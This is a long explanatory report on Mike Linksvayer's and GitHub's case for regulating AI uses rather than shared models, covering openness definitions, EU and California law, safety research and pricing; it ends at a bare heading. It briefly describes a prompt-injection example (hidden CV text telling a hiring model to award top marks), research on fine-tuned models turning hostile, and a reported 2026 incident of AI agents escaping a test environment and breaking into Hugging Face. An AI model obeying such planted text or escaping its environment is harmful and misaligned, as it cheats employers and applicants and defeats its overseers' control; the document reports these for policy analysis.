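# Mike Linksvayer on open AI and regulating uses rather than code

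## Who Mike Linksvayer is and what he means by open AI

Mike Linksvayer is a technology policy executive at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where software developers store and share code. He has worked for more than two decades on the legal and organisational side of open source, software whose licence lets anyone read, change and pass on the code. He has also written about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022, and he thinks AI rules should be based on the area in which someone uses AI rather than on the technology itself.

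He has joined a dispute about what AI developers give away. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it as a file that anyone can download, which they cannot fully take back. Supporters expect publication to spread the technology and let outsiders inspect it, while critics worry that criminals will get the file too. People on both sides call very different releases "open", and much of Linksvayer's writing on AI is about what the word should mean.

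### From Creative Commons to GitHub

In 2003 Linksvayer joined Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard copyright licences so that authors can let strangers reuse their work without negotiating each time. He became its first chief technology officer, then vice president, and in 2012 a senior fellow, according to *A big thanks to Mike Linksvayer* (Casserly and Ito, 2012). Casserly and Ito were its chief executive and board chair, so their account is a better guide than the Foundation for American Innovation's author page, *Mike Linksvayer* (2025), which calls him a former executive director. They credit him with helping to move Wikipedia to the BY-SA licence, which lets anyone reuse an article if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. They also credit him with bringing "exaggerated skepticism" to the organisation's programmes.

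In April 2013 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that gives free-software projects a legal home, appointed Mike Linksvayer a volunteer director. He already sat on the committee that vets projects applying to join, according to *Conservancy Formalizes its Evaluation Committee and Appoints a New Director* (2013). He has since left the board, and the Conservancy's current *Directors* page does not list him.

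Linksvayer has worked at GitHub since 2015. He led the company's open source compliance and then became Head of Developer Policy, according to the OECD's biography, *Mike Linksvayer*. By September 2025 his title was Vice President of Policy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

### Which words are his

Four documents carry most of his case on AI, and he speaks in his own voice in only some of them.

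The earliest is *OSI’s Deep Dive is an essential discussion on the future of AI*, an essay Linksvayer wrote in September 2022 for the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. GitHub was a sponsor of the Initiative's series of discussions on AI, and the essay was labelled "sponsor opinion". Linksvayer writes as GitHub's Head of Developer Policy and often uses "we".

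Tech Wire Asia's November 2023 interview, *GitHub’s vision on AI, open source, and the new frontier of innovation*, needs more care because the advice to regulate by area of deployment appears only in the reporter's paraphrase. Linksvayer's direct quotations are mostly about productivity, skills and Copilot, GitHub's AI tool for writing code.

The longest document is a 22-page filing of 27 March 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, had asked for comments on AI models that anyone can download, and GitHub (2024) answered its questions one by one. Linksvayer, as VP of Developer Policy, and Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager, signed the last page on the company's behalf. It is unclear which of them drafted which sentence, so this report attributes the filing's claims to GitHub. Two footnotes credit Linksvayer with other GitHub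 filings on software security, one sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director in November 2023 and one to the cybersecurity agency CISA in February 2024.

The fourth document, a research paper titled *Calibrating Openness in AI*, appeared outside GitHub. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published it in September 2025 and lists it on Linksvayer's author page, though the listing doesn't show whether he had co-authors. The paper's executive summary has the most developed account of openness in the record.

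Later sources contain little by him on open AI. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, lists a short GitHub post by him from November 2025, but it is about the right to challenge bad patents. In 2026 GitHub joined a coalition asking for changes to California's AI Transparency Act, but the company's post about it does not quote him.

### What GitHub stands to gain

Much of the record is in GitHub's name, so the company's interests matter. In the filing, GitHub said it had more than 100 million developers on its platform, who shared software "at every layer of the AI stack" as well as AI models. A law that put duties on whoever publishes a model would affect GitHub's users, and possibly GitHub as their host.

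The company's second stake is Copilot, its coding assistant, which would be regulated lightly under a rule that scales with the riskiness of the use. The interview in Tech Wire Asia describes Copilot as primarily a productivity tool, while AI for "classifying people" calls for deeper thought. That may well be the right distinction, but it also serves the company's commercial interest.

Microsoft (2026), GitHub's parent company, hosts an open letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. According to *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, dozens of technology companies signed the letter, dated 24 July 2026, which asked the US government to hold off on premature restrictions on open models.

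Some of the financial incentives favour proprietary models, though. GitHub told NTIA that openly licensed models would drive down costs by putting competitive pressure on proprietary models sold as a service, and Microsoft sells many of those. Linksvayer had also promoted open licences for twelve years before he joined GitHub. His employer's stake is a good reason to check his evidence closely, but it doesn't fully explain his views.

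### A volunteer model and a hiring tool

The argument depends on who does what between a model's training and its effects on people. An invented example makes these roles easier to distinguish.

Suppose a group of volunteers wants to release a free language model. They gather a large body of text, rent computers and run a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Then they post the weights online. Anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it by training it further, which engineers call fine-tuning. GitHub would call the volunteers the model developer, because they train the model and decide how to make it available.

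A company downloads the file and builds a tool to screen job applicants. Its engineers write the instructions that tell the model what to look for in a CV. They connect the tool to a database of applications, add a filter that hides names, and choose the score below which an applicant gets a rejection. The model plus all these additions is an AI system. Once the company runs the system on real applicants, it is also the deployer. (If it sold the tool to other employers, each employer using it would be a deployer, and the company would be a supplier standing between them and the volunteers.)

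Hiring, credit and medicine are high-risk uses, because errors there can seriously harm people's rights or safety. The volunteers had no such use in mind, and the same weights could also run a recipe assistant. But if the model learned from its training text to mark down people with gaps in their careers, the company downloaded that bias with the model and may not know about it.

GitHub divides the risks of AI systems into reckless use and malicious use. Reckless use is careless deployment that causes unintended harm, and GitHub's examples include biased decisions, accidents and leaked data. The company would be reckless if it let the tool reject people without ever checking whom it rejects. Malicious use is deliberate, as in fraud, hacking or harassment. An example would be a swindler who downloads the volunteers' weights and uses the model to write fake job offers that collect bank details.

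Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. GitHub asks regulators to measure this risk by comparing releases with closed commercial models and with what people can find in books or by internet search. The volunteers' release added little harm if the swindler could have got equally convincing letters from a commercial chatbot, and more if every commercial chatbot would have refused.

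### Openness as a question, then as a licence

In 2022 Linksvayer had no definition of open AI. He asked in the essay "what does it mean for an AI system to be open source?" and showed why the software answer does not carry over. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. Open source means sharing the source code, the form a programmer would prefer to edit. A trained model has no obvious equivalent. Linksvayer wondered whether a model could ever be "its own preferred form for modification", and if not, which of the ingredients used to make it would also need an open licence. He also raised the case of training data full of personal information, which a developer may have good reason to withhold.

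By March 2024 GitHub was using licences to distinguish open source models from other models with available weights. It called weights "available" when the public could get direct access to them and so run or modify the model. To count as open source, a model also needed a licence that let anyone read, modify, redistribute and use it for any purpose. GitHub deferred on the details to the Open Source Initiative, which was still drafting a definition for AI.

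If the volunteers' licence forbids any use in hiring, because they distrust machines that judge people, the model is not open source. The file is as easy to download as before, but the company can no longer lawfully build its tool. A model whose licence shuts out competitors is not open source either, and GitHub cited Meta's Llama 2 and the Emirati model Falcon 180B as having commercial restrictions of that sort. Linksvayer mentioned licences with ethical conditions in his 2022 essay without taking sides, but GitHub opposed them in the filing, arguing that their terms are often ambiguous, clash with one another and are hard to enforce.

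Open licences are also perpetual and irrevocable, which is why developers rely on them. GitHub explained this in its 2026 objection to the California bill, which would have required developers to revoke a licence when someone downstream broke certain obligations. For the hiring company, an irrevocable licence means the volunteers cannot withdraw permission after it has built its product.

GitHub was less consistent about how much a developer has to publish. In the filing it compared weights to "a compiled software library". That comparison counts against calling weights alone open source, since open-source programmers don't accept a compiled library in place of the source. The comparison is imperfect, though, because developers often fine-tune weights but rarely edit compiled code. Two weeks later, GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* (2024) described open-source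 AI as weights together with code and other components, a stricter test than the licence test in the filing.

### Three axes and three baselines

The 2025 paper replaces the single test with three separate measurements. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary calls them axes.

Materials are what the developer publishes. The volunteers might release only the weights, or add the training code, documentation and training text. They may not be free to release the text, because other people own the copyright in much of it. The summary treats copyright and the rules on text and data mining as especially decisive for open models.

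Permissions are what others may do with the materials, so this is where the licence test of 2024 survives.

Production context is how people organise the development and upkeep of the model. The volunteers could train it in public and take contributions from strangers, or work in private and post a finished file. GitHub had already drawn this contrast in its filing. Its examples of open development were EleutherAI, a research collective that let the public see the training of its model GPT-NeoX 20B, and TinyLlama, a project that posted unfinished versions.

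The summary also names three baselines, or standard levels of release, without defining them. The table gives the usual meaning of each, with current examples.

| Baseline | What anyone can download | What the licence allows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publicly available weights | The weights | Whatever the developer chooses, possibly very little | Qwen 3.8-Max, large version |
| Open weights | The weights | Broad use, modification and sharing | Qwen 3.8-Max, small version; Kimi K2 |
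| Open-source AI | The weights, the code and the other components needed to study and change the model | Use for any purpose | OLMo |

Qwen 3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how one model family can fall on two levels. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software industry analysts, reports that Alibaba released a version with 27 billion parameters (individual weights) under Apache, a standard open-source software licence, and put the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that restrict commercial use. The hiring company could build on the small version without asking anybody, but it would need to read the licence before building on the large one. The small version still falls short of open-source AI, because the Apache licence doesn't oblige Alibaba to release any training data.

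Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights, but RedMonk does not consider it open source, even though Moonshot attached the name of the permissive MIT licence to it. Its successor K3 has a more restrictive licence. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data and code.

This ranking depends on only two of the axes, permissions and materials. The second baseline requires broader permissions than the first, and the third mostly requires more materials than the second. A model could meet the third baseline even if a single company made every decision about it in private, so it is hard to judge from the summary how much weight Linksvayer puts on the production axis. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a policy paper, goes further on production, counting the team, collaborative development and governance as layers of open source alongside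 the licence.

The same paper calls the definition of open-source AI "unsettled", and usage supports this. Stanford HAI's article on open-weight models, *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), discusses Kimi K3 despite its restrictive licence. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also don't use a single scale of openness. Their law review article considers the openness of each component separately and weighs the advantages and disadvantages for each policy goal.

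People who agree on the vocabulary can still disagree about which level of openness to aim for. The Stanford article presents James Landay's view that the debate over open weights is worth having but wrongly framed, and that science and society need fully open-source models. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary pairs different levels with different goals: open weights with spreading the technology, light documentation with auditing, and publicly funded complete releases with science.

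## The case for regulating uses instead of shared code

In his November 2023 interview with Tech Wire Asia, Linksvayer recommended regulating AI according to the risk of each application, with requirements for high-risk applications tailored to their field. On that view, hiring law would govern a tool that screens applicants, and medical law would govern a tool that reads scans. He also wanted policymakers to regulate commercial AI products and services instead of the open source developers whose components those products and services use.

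The interview gives his conclusion and little of the reasoning. Most of the reasoning is in the filing that he and Cihon signed for GitHub four months later, and it runs roughly like this:

1. AI models are general-purpose, as software is, and what makes them dangerous is the particular application. (GitHub)
2. The harm depends on the whole AI system, the setting and the user's intent. (GitHub)
3. People who share a model cannot fully determine what others do with it, and open source licences disclaim warranty and liability. (GitHub)
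4. Deployers and commercial suppliers choose the use, so they can assess it and correct it. (GitHub assumed this more than argued for it.)
5. So the heavier duties belong with them. (GitHub, and Linksvayer in the interview)

### How far the premises hold

A US executive order defined "dual-use" models partly by their size and partly by their ability to perform dangerous tasks. GitHub responded that a model is dual-use only because of what people use it for. That seems right for the volunteers' language model, but it is less convincing for a model fine-tuned for a single purpose. GitHub's own hosting rules forbid models modified for malicious ends, so the company already judges some models before anyone uses them.

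The claim about whole systems has good technical support. Engineers can make a model much more capable after training by connecting it to tools, or to software that splits a task into steps and feeds the results back in. A regulator who tested only the weights would miss these added capabilities. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) makes a similar point and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of the model alone.

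GitHub accepted that a model can matter a great deal without determining the outcome on its own. It asked US standards bodies to explain which levels of performance "may weigh against open release". It preferred rules on systems and uses "absent specific evidence of model-level risks". This preference is a default with an exception, and how often the exception applies depends on the evidence about marginal risk.

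The premise about control is true only after release. Before then, the volunteers choose the training text and what to test for, and they can decide not to publish. Slater proposes basing an actor's duties on their "actual knowledge and control". Under that rule, the volunteers would not have to police strangers, but they could still be held responsible for a defect they knew about when they posted the file.

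The warranty point is weaker than it seems, because a disclaimer sets terms between the volunteers and the company, and the rejected applicant never agreed to it. A better argument is that it is unfair to make volunteers pay for compliance when they earn nothing from the work they give away, though this hardly applies to Alibaba or Meta.

California has already applied this reasoning to ordinary software. A 2025 law required providers of operating systems to collect each user's age and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but many versions of the free operating system Linux come from small volunteer teams and may have no central user accounts. According to Slater, legislators then exempted software components and anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

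### Carelessness and crime

GitHub asked government to regulate reckless use first, and to address malicious use through criminal justice and emergency national security plans. It argued that open weights pose no more risk from reckless use than closed models do, and may pose less if the developer publishes good documentation.

Duties on deployers work well against reckless use because a careless company is easy to find and has reasons to obey. If the law requires the hiring company to test its tool, it will probably do so, but the swindler who writes fake job offers will ignore the requirement. GitHub conceded that open weights add some risk of such fraud, since a criminal can build a system without the filters and monitoring that closed services often have.

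Businesses that make misuse easy fall between the careless company and the swindler. GitHub reasoned that few people can fine-tune a model, more can run one, and far more can use a finished app. It therefore wanted close scrutiny of apps and services that run models for the public, especially those that generate deepfakes. Regulators can enforce a rule about uses against such a website even if they never enforce it against each visitor. In March 2024, GitHub was also reassured by the scarcity of machine learning expertise, but AI coding agents have since made machine learning work much easier for amateurs.

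Some cases belong to both categories. GitHub listed prompt injection under reckless use, although it takes an attacker to carry it out. In the hiring example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV, telling the model to give the CV top marks. The applicant is cheating, but the company was careless to let the tool follow instructions in a CV, and the company is the one that can fix it.

### Who tests the hiring tool, and who pays

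GitHub didn't work through a case like the hiring tool, but its principles give fairly definite answers.

The volunteers would publish a datasheet describing the training text and a model card describing what the model can do, how they tested it and which uses are out of scope. This would take them some unpaid time.

The company would test the tool. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them with a career gap. The tool advances 320 of the 800 applicants without a gap (40%) and 40 of the 200 with one (20%). The gap may not be the reason, because people with gaps may also have less experience. So the engineers copy the 200 CVs, fill each gap with an unremarkable job, and run the tool on the copies. If it now advances 70, the gap (or the missing job) kept 30 people from advancing. The engineers can then change the instructions, swap in another model, or fine-tune this one, and see which change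 removes the difference.

The company would also pay for the tests, since it profits from the tool. A supplier that sold the tool to many employers could run most of these tests once and spread the cost over its customers. If nobody tests the tool, applicants bear the harm from any faults in it.

Some proposed rules already regulate how AI is used. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the No Robo Bosses Act, which the state legislature passed in 2026. It would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on the output of an automated system. An employer who relied primarily on such a system would have to notify the worker and have a human corroborate the result. These duties apply to employment decisions and fall on the employer, regardless of who trained the model.

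The argument is weakest where it assumes that deployers can assess and correct what they use, because some defects start in training. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 position paper from GitHub and five other organisations, describes one such defect. Lensa, an app that turns photos into glamorous portraits, produced sexualised images of women. A reporter traced this to pictures in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, the open model the app used. The app's makers could filter the results or fine-tune the model, and open weights gave them more room to do so than a closed service would. But they couldn't remove the pictures from a model that someone else had already trained.

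Small deployers may not be able to find such a defect. A shop with twelve employees has too few applicants for the test above, and probably nobody who could run it. In the same position paper, the coalition argued that volunteer projects could not afford quality management staff or independent auditors. Many small employers could make the same argument. A thousand deployers would also waste effort looking for one flaw that the developer could have found once.

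GitHub asked government to fund open test suites and to help developers with few resources run evaluations. California is instead trying to organise the private market for checks. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state will set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bar unregistered people from conducting the audits the law covers. Registration may make audits more trustworthy, but the shop would still have to pay for one.

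### The case for duties on developers

Several lawmakers and companies think some duties have to fall on whoever trains the model. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed obligations for all "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many tasks, and its draft appeared to deny them the exemption for open source. The California state senator Scott Wiener has written two bills that regulate developers. OpenAI, according to Xinhua, wants the US Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules, which would depend on what a model can do and not on who deploys it. (OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, so its interests deserve as much suspicion as GitHub's.)

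GitHub replied in the 2024 filing that upstream developers "should be supported to adopt best practices", while companies that build products from their work should meet higher expectations. The hiring company would learn from the documentation what the model is unfit for, and act on that information. This depends on the developer's goodwill, and a careless developer has the least to gain from an honest model card. Developers also can't document defects that nobody looked for.

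GitHub had accepted more than voluntary practice a year earlier. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, which introduced the coalition's paper, GitHub warned that the EU might regulate upstream projects as if they were commercial products. But in the paper, the coalition endorsed compulsory baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model put on the market or into service. It wanted to limit the more demanding duties to models in commercial use or above some threshold. Its objections were mostly practical. For example, the draft required developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had been an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

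That is a more moderate position than "regulate uses, not code", and probably a better one.

### What the law does now

The final EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mixes the two approaches. Article 2 exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, but the exemption ends when somebody markets the system or puts it into service for a high-risk use. It also doesn't cover practices that the Act bans, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfake generators. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the free licence on the weights wouldn't exempt the company. Because it built the tool, it would count as the system's provider as well as its deployer, and would have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight.

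The volunteers would have lighter duties. Article 53 excuses developers of general-purpose models from two documentation duties if they use a free licence and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption is slightly odd because the coalition had called detailed documentation necessary for any successful open source project.

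The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. So for the largest models, the EU doesn't rely on rules about uses.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

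California has gone further towards regulating developers. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill SB 1047 because it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether the systems were deployed in high-risk settings. His reasoning is very close to Linksvayer's argument. But according to CIO Dive, Newsom also objected that the bill did not address smaller developers, which points towards more regulation of developers.

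A year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, stresses that this law applies to companies that develop models, not to businesses that use them. Developers with revenue above $500 million must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. CIO Dive adds that they must publish the frameworks and that the law protects whistleblowers. The volunteers would be exempt from these duties because their revenue is too low, regardless of whether their model is open.

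### The California dispute over revoking licences

GitHub thinks that if society wants to forbid a use, it should do so by law rather than through licences, a position it summed up as "Clarity in law, not ambiguity in license terms". Besides its complaints about the wording and enforcement of ethical licences, it argued in the 2024 filing that licence terms do not deter malicious users.

Restrictive licences don't always stop people from building on a model, though. The coalition's 2023 paper praised BLOOM, a multilingual model whose licence restricts some uses. Outside researchers had adapted it to new languages and built a chat system on it.

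California's AI Transparency Act went against GitHub's principle by using licences to enforce a law. The act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires developers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio to embed a hidden mark in the output so that people can check where it came from. At first it covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. According to the text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, a developer that knew a licensee had removed the marking feature had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

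In 2026 Senator Josh Becker proposed SB 1000 to update the Act before it took effect on 2 August. The June draft removed the user threshold to cover small developers too. It also required developers to write compliance into their licences and terminate a violator's permission within 72 hours. The draft limited this to "identifiable" licensees and said that developers need not monitor anyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 June hearing, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), recorded no opposition.

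A week later, Tucker (2026) announced in *Advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act to protect open source* that GitHub had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments. An account called "mlinksva", which matches Linksvayer's GitHub email address, shared Tucker's post on Hacker News. GitHub argued that developers cannot revoke an irrevocable licence and don't need to, because the law already covers anyone who modifies and deploys a system. It preferred the approach of an EU code of practice, under which developers only have to document good practice for downstream users.

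The sharpest reply came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, where Linksvayer used to be a director. *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026) called the objection sophistry and argued that no widely used generative system is free software, and that GitHub had not named one that the law would block. Permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms, so a company could add the one California wanted. The GPL, which requires people to share their changes on the same terms, already ends for anyone who breaks it. It also requires distributors to stop distributing if another law conflicts with it.

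In a reply under the Software Freedom Conservancy's post (2026) about the article, an unnamed critic argued that open source licences allow modification, so a licensee who removes the marking feature has not broken the licence. A developer who terminates the licence anyway would be the one in breach. If the developer instead writes the restriction into the licence, the licence is no longer open source.

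The critic has the stronger argument here. Adding a term to an MIT licence is legal, but the result restricts how people may modify the software, which the definition of open source doesn't allow. Under Kühn's solution for the GPL, everyone in the chain ends up having to stop distributing the work, which is roughly what GitHub feared. Kühn's challenge to name an affected system was fair, but the coalition could have named FLUX.1 [schnell], an image model that Black Forest Labs released under the Apache licence in 2024. Kühn might answer that weights without their training data aren't free software, but the licence would be just as irrevocable.

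Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the compromise. A developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules still has 72 hours to act, but can now send a notice instead of terminating the licence. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General.

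The coalition got most of what it wanted on licences, though the timing alone doesn't prove that its letter caused the change. An open source developer can send the notice and leave the licence intact. The order to stop using the system now comes from the statute, as GitHub had argued it should.

The result went the other way on who carries the duties. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, whatever its size. If the volunteers released an image generator, they would have to embed marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. It is unclear what that means for open weights, since a user with the files can often delete the step that adds the mark. Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation.

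Websites that offer AI code or weights for download also get new duties on 1 January 2027, according to TechInformed. They must not knowingly host a generative system that fails to add the marks. GitHub appears to fit the definition of such a website.

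## Whether openness serves transparency, safety research and competition

The argument for sparing people who share code and models depends on the sharing doing some good. In the 2022 essay, Linksvayer described three things that open source had given AI. The first was tools such as PyTorch, free software that many researchers use to train models. The second was developers' practice of building on one another's models, much as programmers build on shared libraries. The third was an "information commons" of freely available text that models learn from, including Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. He thought that without this commons, AI would have developed more slowly and large companies with their own data would have kept more control over it.

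Only the second of these involves publishing trained models. Most of the essay's argument would still hold if every developer kept its weights private, so the case for open weights needs more support.

### What an outsider can see

Linksvayer wrote in 2022 that open source tools such as InterpretML help developers make AI systems more transparent, and that others such as AIF360 help them measure bias. Microsoft's InterpretML builds models simple enough for a person to follow and estimates which inputs affected a more complicated model's output. IBM's AIF360 compares how a system treats different groups of people.

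Neither tool needs the system being tested to be open. The hiring tool in the earlier example advanced 40% of applicants without a career gap and 20% of those with one. A standard AIF360 measure divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's. The result here is 0.5, where 1 would mean equal treatment. The company can calculate this from its own records, even if it rents a closed model.

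By 2025 Linksvayer was making a more specific claim, which the Foundation for American Innovation summarized as "lightweight documentation bundles enable audit". Whether these bundles enable an audit depends on what the auditor wants to see.

Suppose a rejected job applicant suspects that the company's hiring tool marks people down for career gaps. If she knew which model the company used, and its weights were public, she could run it on her CV with and without the gap. But she couldn't tell from the weights why she was rejected. GitHub conceded in its 2024 filing that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, "cannot explain how large foundation models produce specific outputs". Researchers have made progress since then, but not enough to give her a reliable answer.

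The weights also don't show her what data the model was trained on. The reporter could trace Lensa's sexualised portraits to their source because the dataset behind Stable Diffusion was open to inspection, but most models with downloadable weights come without their data. Even the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, first released in October 2024, requires code, parameters and "data information", as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it. A developer can meet that definition without releasing the data itself, so an auditor would still have to take the developer's word about what was in the training text.

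Publishing a model does not reveal how a company uses it. An employer that screens job applicants with an open model still keeps its instructions to the model, its filter and its cut-off score on its own servers. GitHub argued that better documentation helps people contest a use that affects them, but an applicant first has to know that a model was used to assess her. She would know if employers had a duty to notify applicants, which fits Linksvayer's preference for regulating uses but has little to do with openness.

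Downloadable weights can even make a deployment harder to monitor. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, lists the inability to monitor such models as one of developers' reasons for keeping components closed. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* presents the same fact as an advantage, because a company that runs its own copy keeps its data under its own security controls and audits. The company can see more than it could with a closed service and the developer can see less, but what the applicant can see does not change.

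So the 2025 claim is right in a limited sense. An auditor can start from a model card, but nobody can check the card against data that the developer has withheld.

### What researchers can do with weights

Tech Wire Asia paraphrased Linksvayer as saying that open source would drive much of the progress in responsible AI. He added that working on open models is often more effective than relying only on APIs, the interfaces through which companies sell access to a model. In the filing, GitHub credited available weights with advances in the interpretability, safety and security of AI.

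A researcher using an API sends text and gets text back, and some companies also offer fine-tuning on their own terms. A researcher with the weights can record the numbers that pass between the model's layers, alter them while the model is running, and see how the answer changes. They can also keep the exact version they tested, so that others can repeat the experiment years later.

GitHub's evidence for the safety benefit was thin. It cited a post on X by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch and Beren Millidge's blog post "Open Source AI Has Been Vital For Alignment". Both know the field, but GitHub was relying on their word. In another footnote, GitHub's list of important interpretability work included research from Anthropic, whose researchers study models whose weights the company does not release.

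Research on "emergent misalignment" from 2025 is a better test. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could find the problem without having the model's weights.

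Explaining the problem took more access than an interface that returns only text can give. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters and public weights. They trained it on bad medical advice, changing it only through nine very small add-ons called adapters. By comparing the model's internal activity during good and bad answers, they found a "misalignment direction", a pattern associated with the bad ones. Removing this pattern from other versions of the model, including some trained on different data, eliminated much of the bad behaviour. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misbehaviour in general, and two mainly to bad medical advice.

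Private access for vetted researchers would probably have been enough for this experiment. GitHub mentioned, in a footnote on staged release, that a developer could share full weights with a chosen set of individuals. But the company then decides who gets access and for how long. GitHub cited an article by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on such a case. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a coding model that academics had used in about a hundred papers. It then kept Codex available through a programme for researchers, which helped, but their access still depended on OpenAI's decision.

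The Alibaba model is small, which raises a harder problem for GitHub. If small models are good enough for most of this research, that supports publishing small models but does little to justify publishing the most capable ones. If they aren't good enough, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, then researchers need access to the internals of the leading closed models, which open releases don't provide.

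Open weights have also helped in an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. According to Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, Hugging Face couldn't work out the extent of the intrusion or contain it using closed American models, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The institute, which has long campaigned for openness, doesn't explain why the closed models failed. If they refused to handle attack code, giving vetted defenders access might have solved the problem.

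Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, proposes narrower protection for research, with a safe harbour only for genuine non-commercial work that meets strict criteria. He would hold other open systems to the same standards as proprietary ones. Soligo's team might well qualify for the safe harbour, but Alibaba, which published the model they depended on, probably would not.

### Cheaper models and a choice of host

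GitHub expected lower prices because available models may "commoditize particular AI capabilities". A company that wants a closed model must buy it from the developer or an approved cloud service. When the weights are public and the licence permits it, anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to the same model, and customers can switch hosts and keep the same model. Closed developers then have to lower their prices for any task that a free model does well enough.

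Users of some models can choose between hosts. *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows well over a dozen hosting offers for each of Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. But only Tencent hosts its Hy4 model, which scores second in the same list.

Prices changed quickly in 2026. In April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the leading open models cost between a sixth and a half as much as leading closed ones. The best open models scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, against 60 for the best closed one. The leading open models did much worse on the hardest tests, scoring 4–12% on research-level physics against 27% for GPT-5.5.

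Open models are not always cheap, though. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04. Two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $0.32 and $0.04.

By autumn, closed models were again the best value at almost every budget. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the strongest model at each budget from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. An open model was strongest at 41% of those budgets in June and at 3% by the end of October. Village is a software company describing its own tool, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the closed models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score highest, while the cheapest models include Gemma 4 31B, whose weights Google publishes.

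How far open models trail the best closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. On its tests of hacking ability, it found a lag of six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

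None of this refutes GitHub's argument, which doesn't require open models to beat closed ones. Customers gain if the threat of a free alternative makes closed developers cut their prices. Speakers at a September 2026 conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with keeping costs down, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. But those two companies also compete with each other and with Google, so it is hard to tell how much they would have cut prices without open models.

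Some large customers have moved some of their AI work to open models. The telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on them and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to a Chinese technology outlet, 机器之心, in *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). But AT&T may be unusual. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that many firms were experimenting with open models in August, but that these were still "far from the norm" in business.

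### Who owns the computers

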